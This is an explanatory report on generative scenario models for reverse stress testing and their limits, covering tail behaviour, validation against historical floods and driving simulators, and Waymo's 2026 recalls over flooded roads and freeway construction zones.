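In a reverse stress test, which works backwards from a bad outcome, Gupta and Deo look for the most likely scenario that would cause it,

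z* = the scenario z with the highest density f(z) among those in which every loss is at least u.

The most likely cause of a failure depends strongly on the shape of the tail. Suppose a bank fails when the sum of two independent factors is too high. If both follow standard Gaussian distributions and the bank fails at a total of 6, the most likely cause is a value of 3 for each, which is about 8,000 times as likely as 6 and 0. If instead each factor has a minimum of 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x², and the bank fails at 100, the most likely cause is 99 and 1, which is about 16,000 times as likely as 50 and 50. If the real factors have these heavier tails, a generator with Gaussian tails would lead the bank to prepare for two moderate shocks at once instead of one enormous shock.

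This makes the method a useful check on the generator as well as the bank. If the generator's most likely flood requires all the rain to fall in a single cell, the engineers can see that something is wrong without a real flood to compare it with.

Matching the tail measure isn't enough to find the most likely scenarios. A generator's density could have a narrow spike far into the tail, with so little probability that it has almost no effect on any stress test, but a search for the highest density would still pick it. Gupta and Deo therefore require the density to match, and prove that the generator's most likely scenarios then approach those of the true distribution. If several scenarios tie for most likely, the generator may lead to a different one than the true distribution would, but not to a less plausible one.

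They illustrate this with five insurers exposed to two kinds of loss. They fit the tail at a level that 6 percent of cases exceed, then search for the most likely way for all five insurers to be in trouble at once. They do this for events with probabilities of about 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, and the answers stay close to the true ones in all three cases. But because they calculated the tail from the known distribution, the example tests the extrapolation to rarer events but not the estimation of the tail from data.

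### What past data cannot settle

Every comparison with real data is limited to the kinds of event in the record. A kind of storm with a one-in-ten chance of occurring in any year has a 48 percent chance of being absent from seven years of data. Even if it is absent from a 139-year record like Padova's, it could still occur as often as once in 46 years. A generator that never produces such storms will pass all the comparisons, and may even score better than one that does, because nothing in the test data resembles them. Reviewers have to look for evidence elsewhere, such as the records of similar cities, deposits left by ancient floods, or physical arguments about what the climate allows.

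Even if a scenario is realistic, the model may be wrong about how the system responds to it. Suppose engineers run the recorded rain from a past flood through their water model, and the model puts the peak at the levee 40 centimetres too low. If the levee then survives a generated storm with 20 centimetres to spare, the result means little, because the model's known error is larger than that margin. Comparing the model with past floods is worth doing, but it covers only floods that have happened. In a larger flood, debris might block a bridge or part of the levee might wash away, and the model may leave out these effects if they weren't needed to reproduce past floods.

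Driving simulators have similar gaps. Some of the rare crashes that Wang and colleagues' diffusion model failed to generate came from odd steering after the cars had collided. That steering is probably a quirk of the simulator, yet the coverage score counts it as a kind of failure the model should have reproduced. Testers can repeat some scenarios on a track and compare the results, but they can't safely do this with the most dangerous ones.

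### Waymo's 2026 recalls

A developer can simulate rare scenes and still find that its software mishandles some conditions on the road. The scenes Waymo presented in February 2026 included a flooded cul-de-sac, but Waymo did not say whether it had also simulated flooded fast roads or freeway construction zones. The later recalls involving those conditions are therefore not evidence that its generated scenes were unrealistic.

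The first recall, of 3,791 vehicles, concerned floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator in May, an empty car came to an impassable flooded section of a 40 mph road on April 20. The car detected the water and slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, but nobody was hurt. Waymo restricted when and where its cars could drive if fast roads might be flooded, while it worked on a permanent fix.

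The second, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles. Six times in April, cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into freeway construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the zones, had wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. It had updated the software on all the affected cars by June 29.

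In later incidents, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between October 1 and November 6 and three more times on November 9, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. After California barred its driverless cars from the state's freeways, Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported on November 23 that these incidents had caused no collisions or injuries and that Waymo was still working on a remedy.
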